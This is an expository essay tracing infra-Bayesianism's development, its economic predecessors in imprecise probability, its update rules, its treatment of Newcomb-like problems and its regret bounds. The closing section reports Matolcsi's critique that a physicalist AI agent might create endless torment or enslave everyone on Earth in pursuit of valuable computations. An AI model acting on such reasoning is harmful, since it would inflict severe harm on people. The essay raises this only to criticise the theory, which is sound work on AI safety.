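Appel concluded that a hypothesis should contain a distribution for each action the agent might take and leave completely open which one is correct. As long as one distribution makes an action likely, Murphy can use it to show the agent what the action would lead to. The infinite reward makes this requirement much stricter, because updating on an action then deletes every distribution that gives the action a probability below 1. If this deletes all of them, the agent expects an infinite reward for that action.

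### The objection that the trick returns what was put in

In 2023, a commenter asked why Kosoy thought the framework handled Newcomb's problem well. The trick gives certain cases infinite utility so that the worst-case calculation ignores them, and the commenter argued that one might as well cross those cases out by hand. They wrote that "we just got out what we put in", and thought the trick's failure with transparent boxes suggested that it did not solve the problem of counterfactuals. They said the framework might be contributing something if the infinite utility arose naturally.

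The 2021 derivation largely meets that condition. The agent starts with a hypothesis that contains no reward for a false prediction, and updating on its own action produces that reward. The derivation also shows that crossing out a case and giving it infinite utility are equivalent for an agent that considers only the worst case, because Murphy won't pick the case either way. The derivation still involves some choice. Appel rejected a g of 0 partly because it gave bad results, and the argument from contradiction further supported a g of 1.

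The derivation does not answer the objection that the hypothesis already contains the solution. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box because the third-person hypothesis excludes the histories in which Omega is wrong. Any decision theory needs a description of the problem, so including Omega's accuracy isn't a fault in itself. But with transparent boxes, the agent's choice depends on whether the state includes its policy, and with cosmic rays, it depends on how the hypothesis treats the agent's actions. The person who writes the hypothesis still has to make both of these modeling choices correctly.

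Kosoy replied that the later mathematics no longer needs Nirvana. In it, the probabilities in an environment may add up to less than 1, so the hypothesis can assign no probability to anything that follows an action contradicting the prediction. For an agent that minimizes losses instead of maximizing rewards, this gives an expected loss of zero, which has the same effect as Nirvana.

Kosoy considered this a detail, however. The commenter judged the framework by how an agent acts on a hypothesis it is given, whereas she cared about whether the agent could learn the right one. According to her, a standard reinforcement learning agent learns to take one box in the original Newcomb's problem if it plays repeatedly, but fails to reach the best possible reward in some other repeated games of this kind. An infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches it in all such games that are pseudocausal.

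This is a stronger reply than the derivation, because an agent that learns which hypothesis is true doesn't need anyone to put the answer in. It still needs a prior that includes the right hypothesis and an algorithm that can find it. Kosoy acknowledged that infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning was a standard for algorithms, not an algorithm. Nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for hypotheses with hidden states, which she said were necessary for counterfactual mugging. She thought it very likely that one existed.

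## What imprecise probability and economics already contained

Economists and statisticians had worked with sets of probability distributions for decades before infra-Bayesianism, and they had also had trouble updating them. Kosoy told AXRP that she had probably only heard vaguely of imprecise probability when she had the idea.

Infra-Bayesianism's update rule had a predecessor in economics. Abram, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised for someone to re-explain the theory, and a commenter there wrote that researchers in imprecise probability had never found a good update rule. Kosoy replied that the correct rule was already in a 1993 paper by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. They treated beliefs as orderings of actions and didn't use a-measures or concave functionals, but she considered the result equivalent.

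Kosoy made the same concession in episode 14 of the AXRP podcast (2022), but she still thought three things she and Appel had done were new: putting the rule into a different mathematical form, combining it with regret bounds and other ideas from reinforcement learning, and applying it to Newcomb-like problems. She did not go into formulas. Comparing the definitions shows more overlap than she mentioned, but also shows that a-measures can do something that sets of distributions provably cannot.

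### Maximin from axioms

Abraham Wald had used the maximin rule in statistics by 1950. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from axioms about preferences, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. The axioms concern acts, where an act assigns a lottery over prizes to each state of the world. Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, restates them in a form that reduces to the following when the agent has observed nothing:

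- **Weak order:** the agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive.
- **Certainty independence:** a preference between two acts stays the same if the agent mixes both, in the same proportion, with an act that gives one fixed lottery in every state.
- **Continuity:** if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixtures of f and h are better than g and others are worse.
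- **Monotonicity:** an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- **Uncertainty aversion:** a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either.
- **Non-degeneracy:** the agent is not indifferent between all acts.

An agent that satisfies these axioms has a utility function u and a unique closed convex set C of probability distributions, and it ranks acts by

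V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)].

Ordinary expected-utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, which also covers mixtures with acts whose outcome is uncertain. Such mixtures can provide a hedge. The agent whose probability for a 1 lies between 0.3 and 0.45 values a ticket that pays $1 on a 1 at 30 cents, so it prefers a certain 35 cents. If each option is mixed half and half with a ticket that pays $1 on a 0, the two half-tickets guarantee 50 cents, while half of the 35 cents plus half a ticket on 0 is worth only 45 cents to the agent. Its preference therefore reverses, which only the weaker axiom allows.

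The set C is a crisp infradistribution, the simplest kind in Kosoy and Appel's theory. When a commenter asked Kosoy in 2019 for a philosophical defence of maximin, she thought one might exist, and the theorem is a defence of that sort.

Peter Walley reached the same object through betting in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, which defines the lower expectation of a gamble as the highest price an agent is willing to pay for it. This price must be at least the gamble's lowest payoff, it must double when the stakes double, and the price for two gambles together must be at least the sum of their separate prices. These conditions hold exactly when the lower expectation is the lowest expected value over some set of distributions. The 30 cents above is a lower expectation.

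Walley did not require the agent to use maximin, however. His agent may have no preference between a ticket on 1 and a certain 40 cents, since the ticket's expected payoff could be anything from 30 to 45 cents. A maximin agent would take the 40 cents, because it is more than the ticket's lowest expected payoff.

### Penalties and weights

In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini generalised the maximin formula in *Ambiguity Aversion, Robustness, and the Variational Representation of Preferences*. Their agent ranks acts by

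V(f) = min over p of ( E_p[u(f)] + c(p) ),

where c is a convex penalty whose lowest value is 0. A distribution with a high penalty is a poor choice for Murphy. If c is 0 on a set and infinite outside it, the formula is ordinary maximin. If c grows with the relative entropy between p and a reference model, it gives the preferences that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent used for robust control in economics. Their planner trusts one model but guards against others near it.

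Kosoy's fuzzy beliefs have the same form, with a penalty of 1 − φ, where φ is the degree of membership. The penalty is convex because φ is concave, and its lowest value is 0 because the highest degree is 1. The mathematical difference is that Kosoy's penalty applies to environments that respond to the agent's actions, so she needed a space in which environments can be mixed.

A fuzzy belief keeps every weight at 1 and varies the constant. In *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions* (2009), Alain Chateauneuf and José Heleno Faro varied the weights instead. They multiplied the expected utility under each distribution by a number that increases as the agent's confidence in that distribution falls. This corresponds to a-measures with weights of at least 1 and no constants.

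| Belief | What Murphy minimises | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp infradistribution | E_p[f] | Gilboa and Schmeidler's set of priors; Walley's lower expectation |
| Fuzzy belief | E_p[f] + b | Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini's penalty |
| Infradistribution with all constants 0 | λE_p[f] | Chateauneuf and Faro's confidence weights |
| General infradistribution | λE_p[f] + b | Covered as a preference by a broader class |

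The broader class in the last row comes from *Uncertainty Averse Preferences* (2011), by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues. It includes every continuous preference that is monotone and averse to uncertainty in Gilboa and Schmeidler's sense, provided that the agent ranks plain lotteries by expected utility. So economists had already described the behavior of an agent that makes one choice with one infradistribution. Any advantage of a-measures must therefore come from updating or from combining several hypotheses.

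### Three update rules in one expression

Suppose the agent learns that the true state lies in Z. Let E(f, g) be the value, before the observation, of a plan that yields f inside Z and g outside it. The infra-Bayesian update ranks the ways of continuing the plan by E(f, g), where g is what the plan would have yielded outside Z.

In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, the 1993 paper that Kosoy cited, Gilboa and Schmeidler pick an act h and rank continuations by E(f, h). They call this an h-Bayesian update, as Pires explains. If h yields the utilities g, the two rankings are the same, which is the equivalence Kosoy acknowledged.

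But Gilboa and Schmeidler argued for setting h to the best possible prize, whatever the agent had planned. The agent then evaluates its options as though it had missed the best outcome because Z occurred, and they thought this disappointment suited a pessimist. In infra-Bayesian terms this is g = 1, the value Appel chose in 2021 for updating on the agent's own action. Gilboa had also used a rule that set h to the worst prize, which corresponds to g = 0.

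For certain sets of priors, the best-prize rule amounts to maximum likelihood updating, in which the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. Kovach (2015) notes in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* that this result holds for sets generated by a convex capacity, a kind of non-additive probability, but not for sets of priors in general.

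A rule that Mark Machina and Schmeidler used in 1992 matches the infra-Bayesian rule more closely. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) describes it. If the agent chose g in advance and Z occurs, it prefers f to f′ exactly when E(f, g) is higher than E(f′, g). The act g is the agent's actual plan, as in Kosoy and Appel's rule for observations.

The standard alternative is full Bayesian updating, which applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. Pires gave it axioms and connects it with what Walley called the generalized Bayes rule. It also fits the expression above. The updated value of f is the number y that solves

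y = E(f, y),

so the imagined payoff outside Z differs from one continuation to the next. This is why the rule can abandon a plan.

The rules give different results in a version of Ellsberg's urn taken from Hanany and Klibanoff. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent's set of probability distributions gives black a probability of 1/3 and red any probability from 1/4 to 5/12. One ball is drawn, and the agent hears whether it is yellow before betting $1 on black or on red. If the ball is yellow, one version of the game pays nothing, and the other pays $1 whichever bet the agent planned.

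If yellow pays nothing, the best bet is black, which guarantees 1/3, while red guarantees only 1/4. If yellow pays $1, the best bet is red, which guarantees 2/3 because red and yellow together always make up two thirds of the urn, while black guarantees only 7/12. The table shows how each rule evaluates the two bets after the agent learns that the ball is not yellow.

| Update rule | Value of black | Value of red | Choice |
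|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian, both versions | 4/9 | 3/7 | Black |
| Maximum likelihood, both versions | 4/9 | 5/9 | Red |
| Infra-Bayesian, yellow pays nothing | 4/7 | 3/7 | Black |
| Infra-Bayesian, yellow pays $1 | 4/9 | 5/9 | Red |

An agent that uses full Bayesian updating abandons its plan in the version where yellow pays $1, and one that uses maximum likelihood updating abandons its plan in the other version. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps to its plan in both. In this example, its updated belief in each version reduces to a single distribution, and the two distributions lie at opposite ends of the original set.

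### What a set of distributions cannot do

Hanany and Klibanoff wanted dynamic consistency without giving up ordinary sets of distributions. Their update rules apply Bayes' rule to only some of the priors, selected according to the agent's plan and the options it had. When yellow pays nothing, the updated probability of black may be any closed interval between 1/2 and 4/7. When yellow pays $1, it may be any closed interval between 4/9 and 1/2. The infra-Bayesian answers are 4/7 in the first case, the highest value these rules allow, and 4/9 in the second, the lowest.

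The permitted ranges change if the agent gets another option. Hanany and Klibanoff add a hedge that pays 19/36 of a dollar on both black and red. The best plans stay the same, but the ranges shrink to between 19/36 and 4/7 in one version and between 4/9 and 17/36 in the other. They prove that no rule that outputs a set of distributions can be dynamically consistent in general if it ignores which other options were available. They also prove that no such rule can always preserve the agent's whole ranking of the plans that agree outside Z. Their own consistency requirement concerns only the best plan.

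The infra-Bayesian rule does both, as long as P, the amount at stake in Z, is above 0. There is no contradiction, because its output need not be a set of distributions. One of Hanany and Klibanoff's own counterexamples shows what the extra terms are for. With payoffs divided by ten to fit between 0 and 1, the best available plan pays 0.5 on black, 0.3 on red and 0.1 on yellow. Two other plans, which also pay 0.1 on yellow, are equally good in advance:

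| Plan | Pays on black | Pays on red | Value in advance | Value after update, set of distributions | Value after update, a-measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.675 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.386 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.357 | 0.375 |

The best plan stays best only if the lowest probability of black in an updated set of distributions is exactly 4/7. With that value, A is better than B, although the agent was indifferent between them.

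In advance, Murphy wants few red balls if red pays more than yellow, and many if it pays less. Once yellow is ruled out, a set of distributions over black and red can change its worst case only where black and red pay the same, so it cannot record the comparison with yellow. The infra-Bayesian update records that comparison in the constant. One of its two extreme members puts weights of 5/9 on black and 5/12 on red, with a constant of 1/36. The other puts 5/9 on black and 25/36 on red, with no constant. The worst case switches from one to the other when red pays 0.1, the amount yellow would have paid.

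Hanany and Klibanoff had thus effectively proved in 2007 that Kosoy would need something more general than convex sets, at least for rules that keep the agent's whole ranking. They chose to require less consistency instead. Both approaches require the agent to remember its plan, so both give up what economists call consequentialism, the principle that preferences after an event should depend only on what can still happen.

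### Sets that never need a hedge

One can also keep full Bayesian updating and restrict the sets. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider did this in 2003 with a condition called rectangularity. Hanany and Klibanoff state it for an event Z and its complement. For any q₁, q₂ and q₃ in the set, the set must also contain the distribution q₄ with

q₄(F) = q₃(Z)·q₁(F | Z) + q₃(not Z)·q₂(F | not Z) for every event F.

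Murphy can then choose what happens after Z independently of what happens if Z does not occur. The agent gains nothing by hedging across the branches, so the plan that is best after Z was already part of the best plan in advance. The condition has to hold for every event the agent may learn, and Epstein and Schneider fix those events beforehand.

When every distribution in a rectangular set gives Z a positive probability, the infra-Bayesian rule ranks continuations as full Bayesian updating does, but it can assign them different values. Suppose the probability of Z ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 across the set, and the agent's plan guarantees a value of 0.5 outside Z. A continuation with a worst-case conditional value of 0.5 is then worth 0.5 under full Bayesian updating and 0.8 under the infra-Bayesian rule. This difference doesn't affect the choices of an agent with one hypothesis, but it can once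 the agent averages over several.

Requiring rectangularity weakens the agent's guarantee in problems where it needs to hedge. In the coin game with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, a rectangular set has to include an environment that behaves like REVERSE HEADS on tails and like COPY on heads. This lowers the guarantee from always saying "tails" from 0.5 to 0.25 and makes the agent indifferent to what it says on heads.

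Rectangularity causes a worse problem in counterfactual mugging. Murphy's single guess about whether the agent pays applies to both branches, but a rectangular set would let Murphy guess separately in each. Murphy could withhold the prize when Omega doesn't ask, as if the agent would refuse, and still guess "pays" when Omega does ask. Paying would then guarantee −0.05 a round and refusing would guarantee 0, so the agent would refuse. Rectangularity, the economists' neatest way to make updating consistent, would therefore have ruled out Kosoy's treatment of predictors.

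Engineers adopted the same independence for planning. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, studied agents that know the probability of moving from one state to another only approximately. For each state s and action a there is a set P(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state, and the value of a state satisfies

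V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of ( r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′) ).

Since Murphy picks separately for each state and action, one can compute the best policy step by step, much as in an ordinary Markov decision process. The dynamic hypotheses in Appel's 2021 restatement generalise this model, in part by allowing a transition set to be empty, which serves the same purpose as Nirvana. The robust models of 2005 assume that the agent already has the transition sets, and include a method for planning with them but not for finding out which are correct.

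### Learning which set is true

Some economists studied how evidence should narrow a set of priors. Kovach imagines an investor, Kate, who consults three experts and then learns that the economy is not growing. The experts had given this event probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. Full Bayesian updating treats all three forecasts as equally credible, while maximum likelihood updating keeps only the third expert's. Kovach's rule keeps every prior that gave the event at least some fraction of the highest probability. With a fraction of 0.8, Kate drops the first expert and keeps the other two.

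An infra-Bayesian Kate would drop no experts, because her weights would record how well each one had done. She would also avoid a defect that Kovach found in his own rule. Under that rule, early news can have a lasting effect because it eliminates priors that later news would have supported. The infra-Bayesian result does not depend on the order of the news, provided that g stays the same.

*Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) comes closer than anything else in this literature to Kosoy's prior over sets. Hill's agent has a nested family of sets of probability distributions. The larger sets express fewer beliefs, but the agent holds those beliefs with more confidence. After an observation, the agent removes from each set the distributions that gave the observation too low a probability, using a lower threshold for larger sets. If 75 out of 100 patients recover in a drug trial, the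 agent might conclude with high confidence that the cure rate is at least 25%, and with less confidence that it is at least 60%.

Hill wanted agents to keep an open mind after a shock, such as an investor whose precise model gave a financial crisis almost no chance. A narrow set whose members all fail the test simply disappears, and the investor falls back on a wider one. An infra-Bayesian agent can do something similar by shifting weight between hypotheses, each of which has its prior weight multiplied by its own P. If a hypothesis is a set of distributions that give Z probabilities between p_low and p_high, and the plan pays a constant w outside Z, the definition of P simplifies to

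P = (1 − w)·p_low + w·p_high.

Suppose the investor's precise model gave the crisis a probability of 0.001, while a second hypothesis left that probability completely open. If w is 0.5, the second hypothesis has a P of 0.5, and its weight relative to the first grows by a factor of 500. If w is 0, its P is 0 and the investor discards it. How far the infra-Bayesian investor shifts toward the second hypothesis therefore depends on how well it would have done without a crisis, which is hard to defend as a response to evidence. Hill's thresholds do not depend on this, but the agent has to choose them.

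Hill and Kovach justify their rules with axioms about preferences before and after an observation. Kosoy wanted a guarantee about the earnings of an agent with a prior over many sets, and none of the economic works compared here proves one.

Learning theorists came closer. In *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Shiau Hong Lim, Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved regret bounds for an agent that has to discover which parts of its world behave randomly and which behave like an adversary. In the thread under Abram's advertisement, Kosoy cited a 2020 result by Tian and colleagues about zero-sum games, which she noted can be read as a regret bound for infra-Bayesian Markov decision processes, with the opponent in Murphy's role.

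So the claim to novelty in learning rests on treating arbitrary incomplete models as the hypotheses in a prior and asking which of these priors an agent can learn. This is a narrower claim than "regret bounds under worst-case uncertainty". In the same thread, Kosoy reported bounds for one such class, bandits with linear rewards and affine sets of distributions. The agent's total regret after n rounds grows roughly as √n, or as log n if the best option is better than the rest by a clear margin. She also doubted the commenter's claim that such guarantees had required a good update rule, and thought good learning algorithms mattered more in practice.

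### Predictors in the economists' framework

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, an act is a function from states to outcomes, and the same set of priors applies to every act. The agent's choice cannot influence which state is real. If the states in Newcomb's problem are "the first box is full" and "the first box is empty", taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the first in each state, and the monotonicity axiom requires the agent to take both.

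Kosoy's construction keeps the decision rule but changes the states and payoffs. The states are now Murphy's two possible guesses, and the agent receives $2,000,000 if the guess is false.

| Act | Murphy guesses "one box" | Murphy guesses "both boxes" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $2,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Neither act is now better in both states, so monotonicity does not decide between them. If the set contains every distribution over the two guesses, the 1989 formula ranks taking one box higher. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent could have solved Newcomb's problem as early as 1989 if the problem had been formulated this way, but none of the earlier works compared here contains that formulation.

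## Whether the objects were harder to find than the theorems were to prove

Between 2017 and 2021, Kosoy and Appel tried representing hypotheses as convex sets of distributions, convex sets of environments, fuzzy beliefs, sets of sa-measures and functions of the policy. They usually replaced an object because it could not represent something they needed. This suggests that finding the right objects was the hard part and that the theorems followed fairly easily.

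### Who did which part

Diffractor and Vanessa's own account seems to support this. They called the subject "unusually tractable" and said there was plenty of work ready for readers with the right mathematical background to start on.

Kosoy supplied most of the objects and most of the theorems, and Appel completed her proof sketches, so they didn't divide the work between objects and theorems. A proof sketch often already contains the key step of the proof. They also wrote that the sequence would not exist if either of them had been absent.

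Working out the details also helped them find the objects. Kosoy found her more general one only after this work showed that the earlier mathematics failed.

In August 2020 Appel and Kosoy listed subjects for later posts, including decision processes with hidden states, a logic of infradistributions, bandits and game theory. Decision processes with hidden states mainly needed new definitions, and Appel covered them eight months later, in April 2021. Bandits needed an algorithm with a proven rate of learning, and Kosoy's paper on them didn't come out until May 2024, almost four years after the list.

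### How Kosoy described her method

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Filan asked Kosoy what doing research looks like for her. She said that she translates informal problems into mathematics and solves the resulting mathematical problems, and that each process feeds into the other. If a model leads to conclusions that make no sense for the original problem, she revises its assumptions. Sometimes a result she finds while only playing with the mathematics suggests a new way to think about the informal problem.

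She begins with the strongest simplifying assumptions that don't make the problem trivial. A model is nontrivial if she can prove something about it that takes real work beyond applying the definitions. She then removes the assumptions one at a time and gradually merges the model with her work on related problems.

The 2017 forecasting paper fits this description because its observer cannot act and has unlimited computing power, yet the proof is still difficult. The later objects removed some of these simplifications by letting the observer act, update as it goes, and face an environment that responds to its policy.

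Kosoy's method makes it difficult to compare finding the objects with proving the theorems. She judges a model partly by what she can prove about it, so when a proof fails, she may change a definition. A reader of the published record would then see a search for the right object, even if the difficulty had been in proving a theorem.

### A definition changed to make learning possible

This happened in infra-Bayesian physicalism, the extension that Kosoy and Appel published in November 2021. An ordinary learning agent needs hypotheses that predict its own observations. The laws of physics aren't enough, because they describe particles and fields, not the pixels of the agent's camera. The agent also needs "bridge rules" to translate one into the other, and these can be far more complicated than the physics.

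A physicalist agent has hypotheses about the universe as a whole, including which programs run in it. It searches each possible universe for places where its own source code is running. The agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there.

To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its program follows that policy. The simplest definition applies this supposition wherever the program runs, but Kosoy found that an agent using this definition could never learn. Somebody might run the program with false memories, so the agent could not tell whether the events it remembered had happened and could not safely update on them.

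Kosoy therefore limited the supposition to continuous histories. When the universe runs the program on a history, that history is continuous only if the universe also runs the program on each earlier part of it and the policy would have taken every action in it. The agent treats what its program does in other cases as a fact about the outside world that it doesn't control. For agents that use a computer, Kosoy also limited the supposition to cases where the computer has given true answers.

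The new definition changes how the agent behaves around predictors. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the first box only if the agent would take one box after pressing either button. A UDT agent takes one box. A physicalist agent might take both, because it doesn't regard the version that pressed the other button as itself, so it doesn't think it can control what that version does.

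Filan asked which guarantees the change had made provable. Kosoy answered that the article had not proved any, but that its ideas should give at least some very simple ones. For example, if an agent can find out which kind of universe it is in through an experiment that requires giving up almost nothing, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start. The same should hold if the agent can learn the result of a computation by running it without giving anything up. About a year later, Kosoy wrote that she had made little progress on the open problems in physicalism and had mostly worked on bandits.

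She had also applied the theory to quantum mechanics, which gives a probability distribution for each measurable quantity but generally no joint distribution for quantities that nobody can measure together. Under her hypothesis, the universe measures all of them. Each quantity keeps its usual distribution, but there is Knightian uncertainty about the correlations between them. Suppose an electron's spin is equally likely to be up or down along each of two perpendicular axes. The probability that it is up along both could then be anything from 0 to 1/2, and the hypothesis is the set of all joint distributions consistent with the separate ones.

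Kosoy could describe this object in a few sentences. She believed she could prove that it reproduces the usual predictions of quantum mechanics, but she had just a sketch of the argument and was fully confident only about some simple special cases. Here, writing down the hypothesis was clearly easier than proving that it works.

### Difficult proofs and difficult reading

LessWrong's *infra bayesianism* page lists reading times of 29 and 39 minutes for the two technical posts of August 2020. David Matolcsi, who has a background in pure mathematics, studied the theory for three months with Kosoy as his mentor and wrote that he was nowhere near understanding it in detail. Kosoy had told him that only three people in the world fully understood the sequence.

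Some of this difficulty came from how general the objects were, as a later treatment of one step shows. Brittany Gelb's introductory series includes the *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* (2025), which works with ordinary probability distributions. For a set of environments E and a policy π, it considers

Λ(π) = { μ^π : μ in E },

where μ^π is the distribution over complete histories that results when π interacts with μ. The section proves that if a sequence of policies approaches π, the corresponding sets approach Λ(π).

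The distance between two histories that agree for the first T steps is at most γᵀ, where γ is below 1. Policies that approach π eventually agree with it for T steps, so everything that can happen in those steps has the same probability under π and under those policies. If a payoff function's value changes by no more than the distance between histories, its expected value under π and under any such policy differs by at most γᵀ, whichever environment in E is the true one. If γ is 0.9 and T is 50, this bound is about 0.005, and it goes to zero as T grows.

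The proof is short because Λ comes from a set of environments. The 2020 belief functions don't have to come from one, so Kosoy and Appel had to add continuity as a condition and carry it through later proofs.

Gelb's section also contains a new proof of a proposition from the 2020 sequence. The original proof had three phases, and the new one explains its ideas in more detail.

Appel later wrote a collection of exercises that lead a reader to reinvent a good part of the theory, and recommended them over the old posts. If a mathematically trained reader can prove many of the basic theorems by doing these exercises, the definitions may well have been harder to discover than the proofs. But the reader has a large advantage over Kosoy and Appel, who didn't know in advance which statements were true. Appel, for example, spent a month working on payoffs from 0 to 1 and then abandoned the work.

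### An easy guarantee and a useful one

Once Kosoy had defined regret for convex sets of environments in 2019, one kind of learning theorem was easy to prove. She noted that if one doesn't care how fast the agent learns, it is easy to come up with a suitable algorithm based on Exp3, a standard method for bandits in which an opponent sets the rewards.

Suppose the agent interacts with the world in separate episodes, and Murphy picks an environment from the true set in each. The agent can treat each policy as an arm of a bandit and use Exp3 to choose among them. The maximin policy earns at least its guaranteed value on average in each episode, whatever Murphy picks. Exp3's average reward approaches or exceeds that of the best single arm, so the agent eventually earns at least the guaranteed value too.

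Kosoy dismissed this as blind trial and error. An agent that sees one bit and chooses between two actions at each step has 16,384 deterministic policies if an episode lasts three steps. With five steps, it has more than four quintillion, which is too many to ever try. The theorem is correct, but the agent doesn't use regularities in the world, and the reason for having incomplete models was to let it do so.

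Kosoy therefore wanted a theorem with a good rate for natural classes of hypotheses. *Linear infra-Bayesian bandits* (2024) presented one for bandits with linear rewards. It had the √n rate she had reported in a comment under the 2022 job advertisement.

She described the algorithm as similar to upper confidence bounds, a family of methods in which the agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that is still plausible given its data. The √n rate has an intuitive explanation. Suppose a false hypothesis predicts δ more reward per round than the agent gets. Chance makes an average over m rounds uncertain by about 1/√m, so the agent needs about 1/δ² rounds to notice the shortfall, by which time it has lost about 1/δ in total.

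In a game of 10,000 rounds, an agent that falls short by 0.1 per round loses about 10 in total, because it notices after about 100 rounds. A shortfall of 0.01 takes the whole game to notice, so the agent loses about 100, which is the square root of 10,000. The agent may never notice a smaller shortfall, but it also loses less from one. If the best arm is better than the others by at least 0.1, small shortfalls don't arise, and regret grows much more slowly.

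Murphy can choose a different distribution in every round. But if the true hypothesis requires every distribution to satisfy the same linear equation, the average outcome will nearly satisfy it too. The agent can therefore reject false equations without learning how Murphy chooses.

Appel and Kosoy's April 2025 paper, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, moved from one class of hypotheses to a general theory. It builds on the decision-estimation coefficient, which compares the reward an agent gives up in a round with the information it gains about which hypothesis is true. A class is hard to learn if every informative choice gives up a lot of reward. The paper's upper and lower bounds on regret are close enough to determine which classes an agent can learn at a power-law rate, meaning that its average regret per round falls at least as fast as some negative power of the number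 of rounds.

The 2025 paper doesn't address how much computation the agent needs. Kosoy had told Filan that this depends on the prior, as it does for ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the general question was largely unanswered. She had "extremely preliminary" results in which finding a policy for some infra-Bayesian decision processes seemed about as hard as in the ordinary case.

These papers are the best evidence that the theorems did not follow easily. Convex sets had been available since 2017 and the definition of regret since 2019, but the general theory took until 2025. The delay is only a rough measure of difficulty, because very few people worked on the theory and they also spent time explaining it and working on physicalism. In her comment under the 2022 advertisement, Kosoy wrote that she had only begun to work on learning algorithms.

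### Which objects lasted

The note recommending Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* to newcomers also says that the 2020 sequence still contains some results not covered elsewhere. The sequence's notation is obsolete, but not all of the objects it introduced are.

| Object | First used | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Convex set of distributions | 2017 | Still the basis of the regret papers and Gelb's introduction |
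| Convex set of environments | 2019 | Gelb uses it to build functions of the policy |
| Fuzzy belief | 2019 | Became a special case of the 2020 theory |
| Nirvana | 2019 | Kosoy now prefers probabilities that add up to less than 1 |
| Measures with negative parts | 2020 | Kosoy and Appel dropped them in their next long post |
| Weights and constants | 2020 | Physicalism favours a restricted form |
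| Function from policy to belief | 2020 | Still in use, often with ordinary sets of distributions |

The regret papers didn't need weights and constants because they study bandit problems, in which the agent makes one choice per round, sees the outcome and starts again. The agent never has to act partway through a round, after an observation has ruled out some branches of its plan, so it has no off-history value to track. An agent facing counterfactual mugging has to track that value because Omega's request arrives partway through the round.

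Kosoy wrote in 2022 that it was not clear which infradistributions the theory needs. Her work on learning pointed to affine sets of distributions, which are more restricted than convex ones. Physicalism seemed to work better with what she called cohomogeneous infradistributions. In these, the weight and the constant of each minimal point add up to 1, so a weight of 0.9 comes with a constant of 0.1. One can read this as a probability distribution that is missing 10% of its probability, with the missing part counted as the best possible outcome.

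The two kinds also had different advantages in the logic of infradistributions. Kosoy thought affine sets might allow efficient algorithms. Combining two beliefs is continuous for cohomogeneous infradistributions but not for ordinary convex sets. Suppose two beliefs are represented by convex sets, and the probability of a 1 is between 0.3 and 0.45 under the first and between 0.45 and 0.6 under the second. Together they imply that it is exactly 0.45. If the second interval starts at 0.451 instead, the beliefs contradict each other, and the value of a ticket on a 1 jumps from 45 cents to the maximum. Kosoy didn't know whether one kind of object could have both advantages.

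The older vocabulary also reappears in more recent work. The University of Sydney listed a talk by Kosoy in November 2025 titled "Nonrealizable learning theory via imprecise probabilities".

The main learning results so far use sets of distributions, which Kosoy already had in 2017 and economists had before her. They do not rely on the weights and constants that she and Appel worked so hard on in 2020. The weights and constants solved a real problem, but the learning theory does not yet cover the cases that most clearly require them.

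### Matolcsi's review

In February 2023, Matolcsi published a mostly critical review of the framework. He had assumed that the many formulas in the posts solved a large part of the problems described at the start. Instead he found many definitions, a lot of theory-building and some conjectures. He very rarely found a desirable property that was provable for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a Bayesian agent whose prior covers all computable environments.

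Matolcsi thought the framework handled predictors well. It seemed to handle non-realizability better than classical learning theory does, but he could not tell by how much. A companion post, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), compares the two in more detail. Kosoy had not designed the theory to deal with traps (mistakes an agent can never undo), which Matolcsi considered AIXI's most serious shortcoming. The theory also did not yet address the enormous amount of data and computation that a very general prior requires.

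He was harsher about physicalism. Its standard objects include sets nested five deep, and he found even the simplest toy example very hard to calculate. He also saw no strong reason why a theory of Occam's razor for agents inside the world should need infra-Bayesianism.

Matolcsi's main objection was to the monotonicity principle, which follows from the definitions. A physicalist agent's utility depends on which computations the universe runs, and no computation can have a value below zero. Such an agent would create endless torment to get an ice cream, because the ice cream has some value and the torment cannot count against it. Matolcsi thought nobody could remove the principle without changing the whole theory, and he considered the framework a failure for that reason.

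Kosoy herself had called this the strongest objection to physicalism, and wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. Matolcsi reports one of her suggestions, that if the available universe is finite, an agent has a reason not to create torment because it takes up room the agent could use for something valuable. He replied that the agent might still enslave everyone on Earth if that helped it fill more of the universe with happy computations later. Better proofs about the same mathematical object would not solve this problem, because the problem lies in the object itself.

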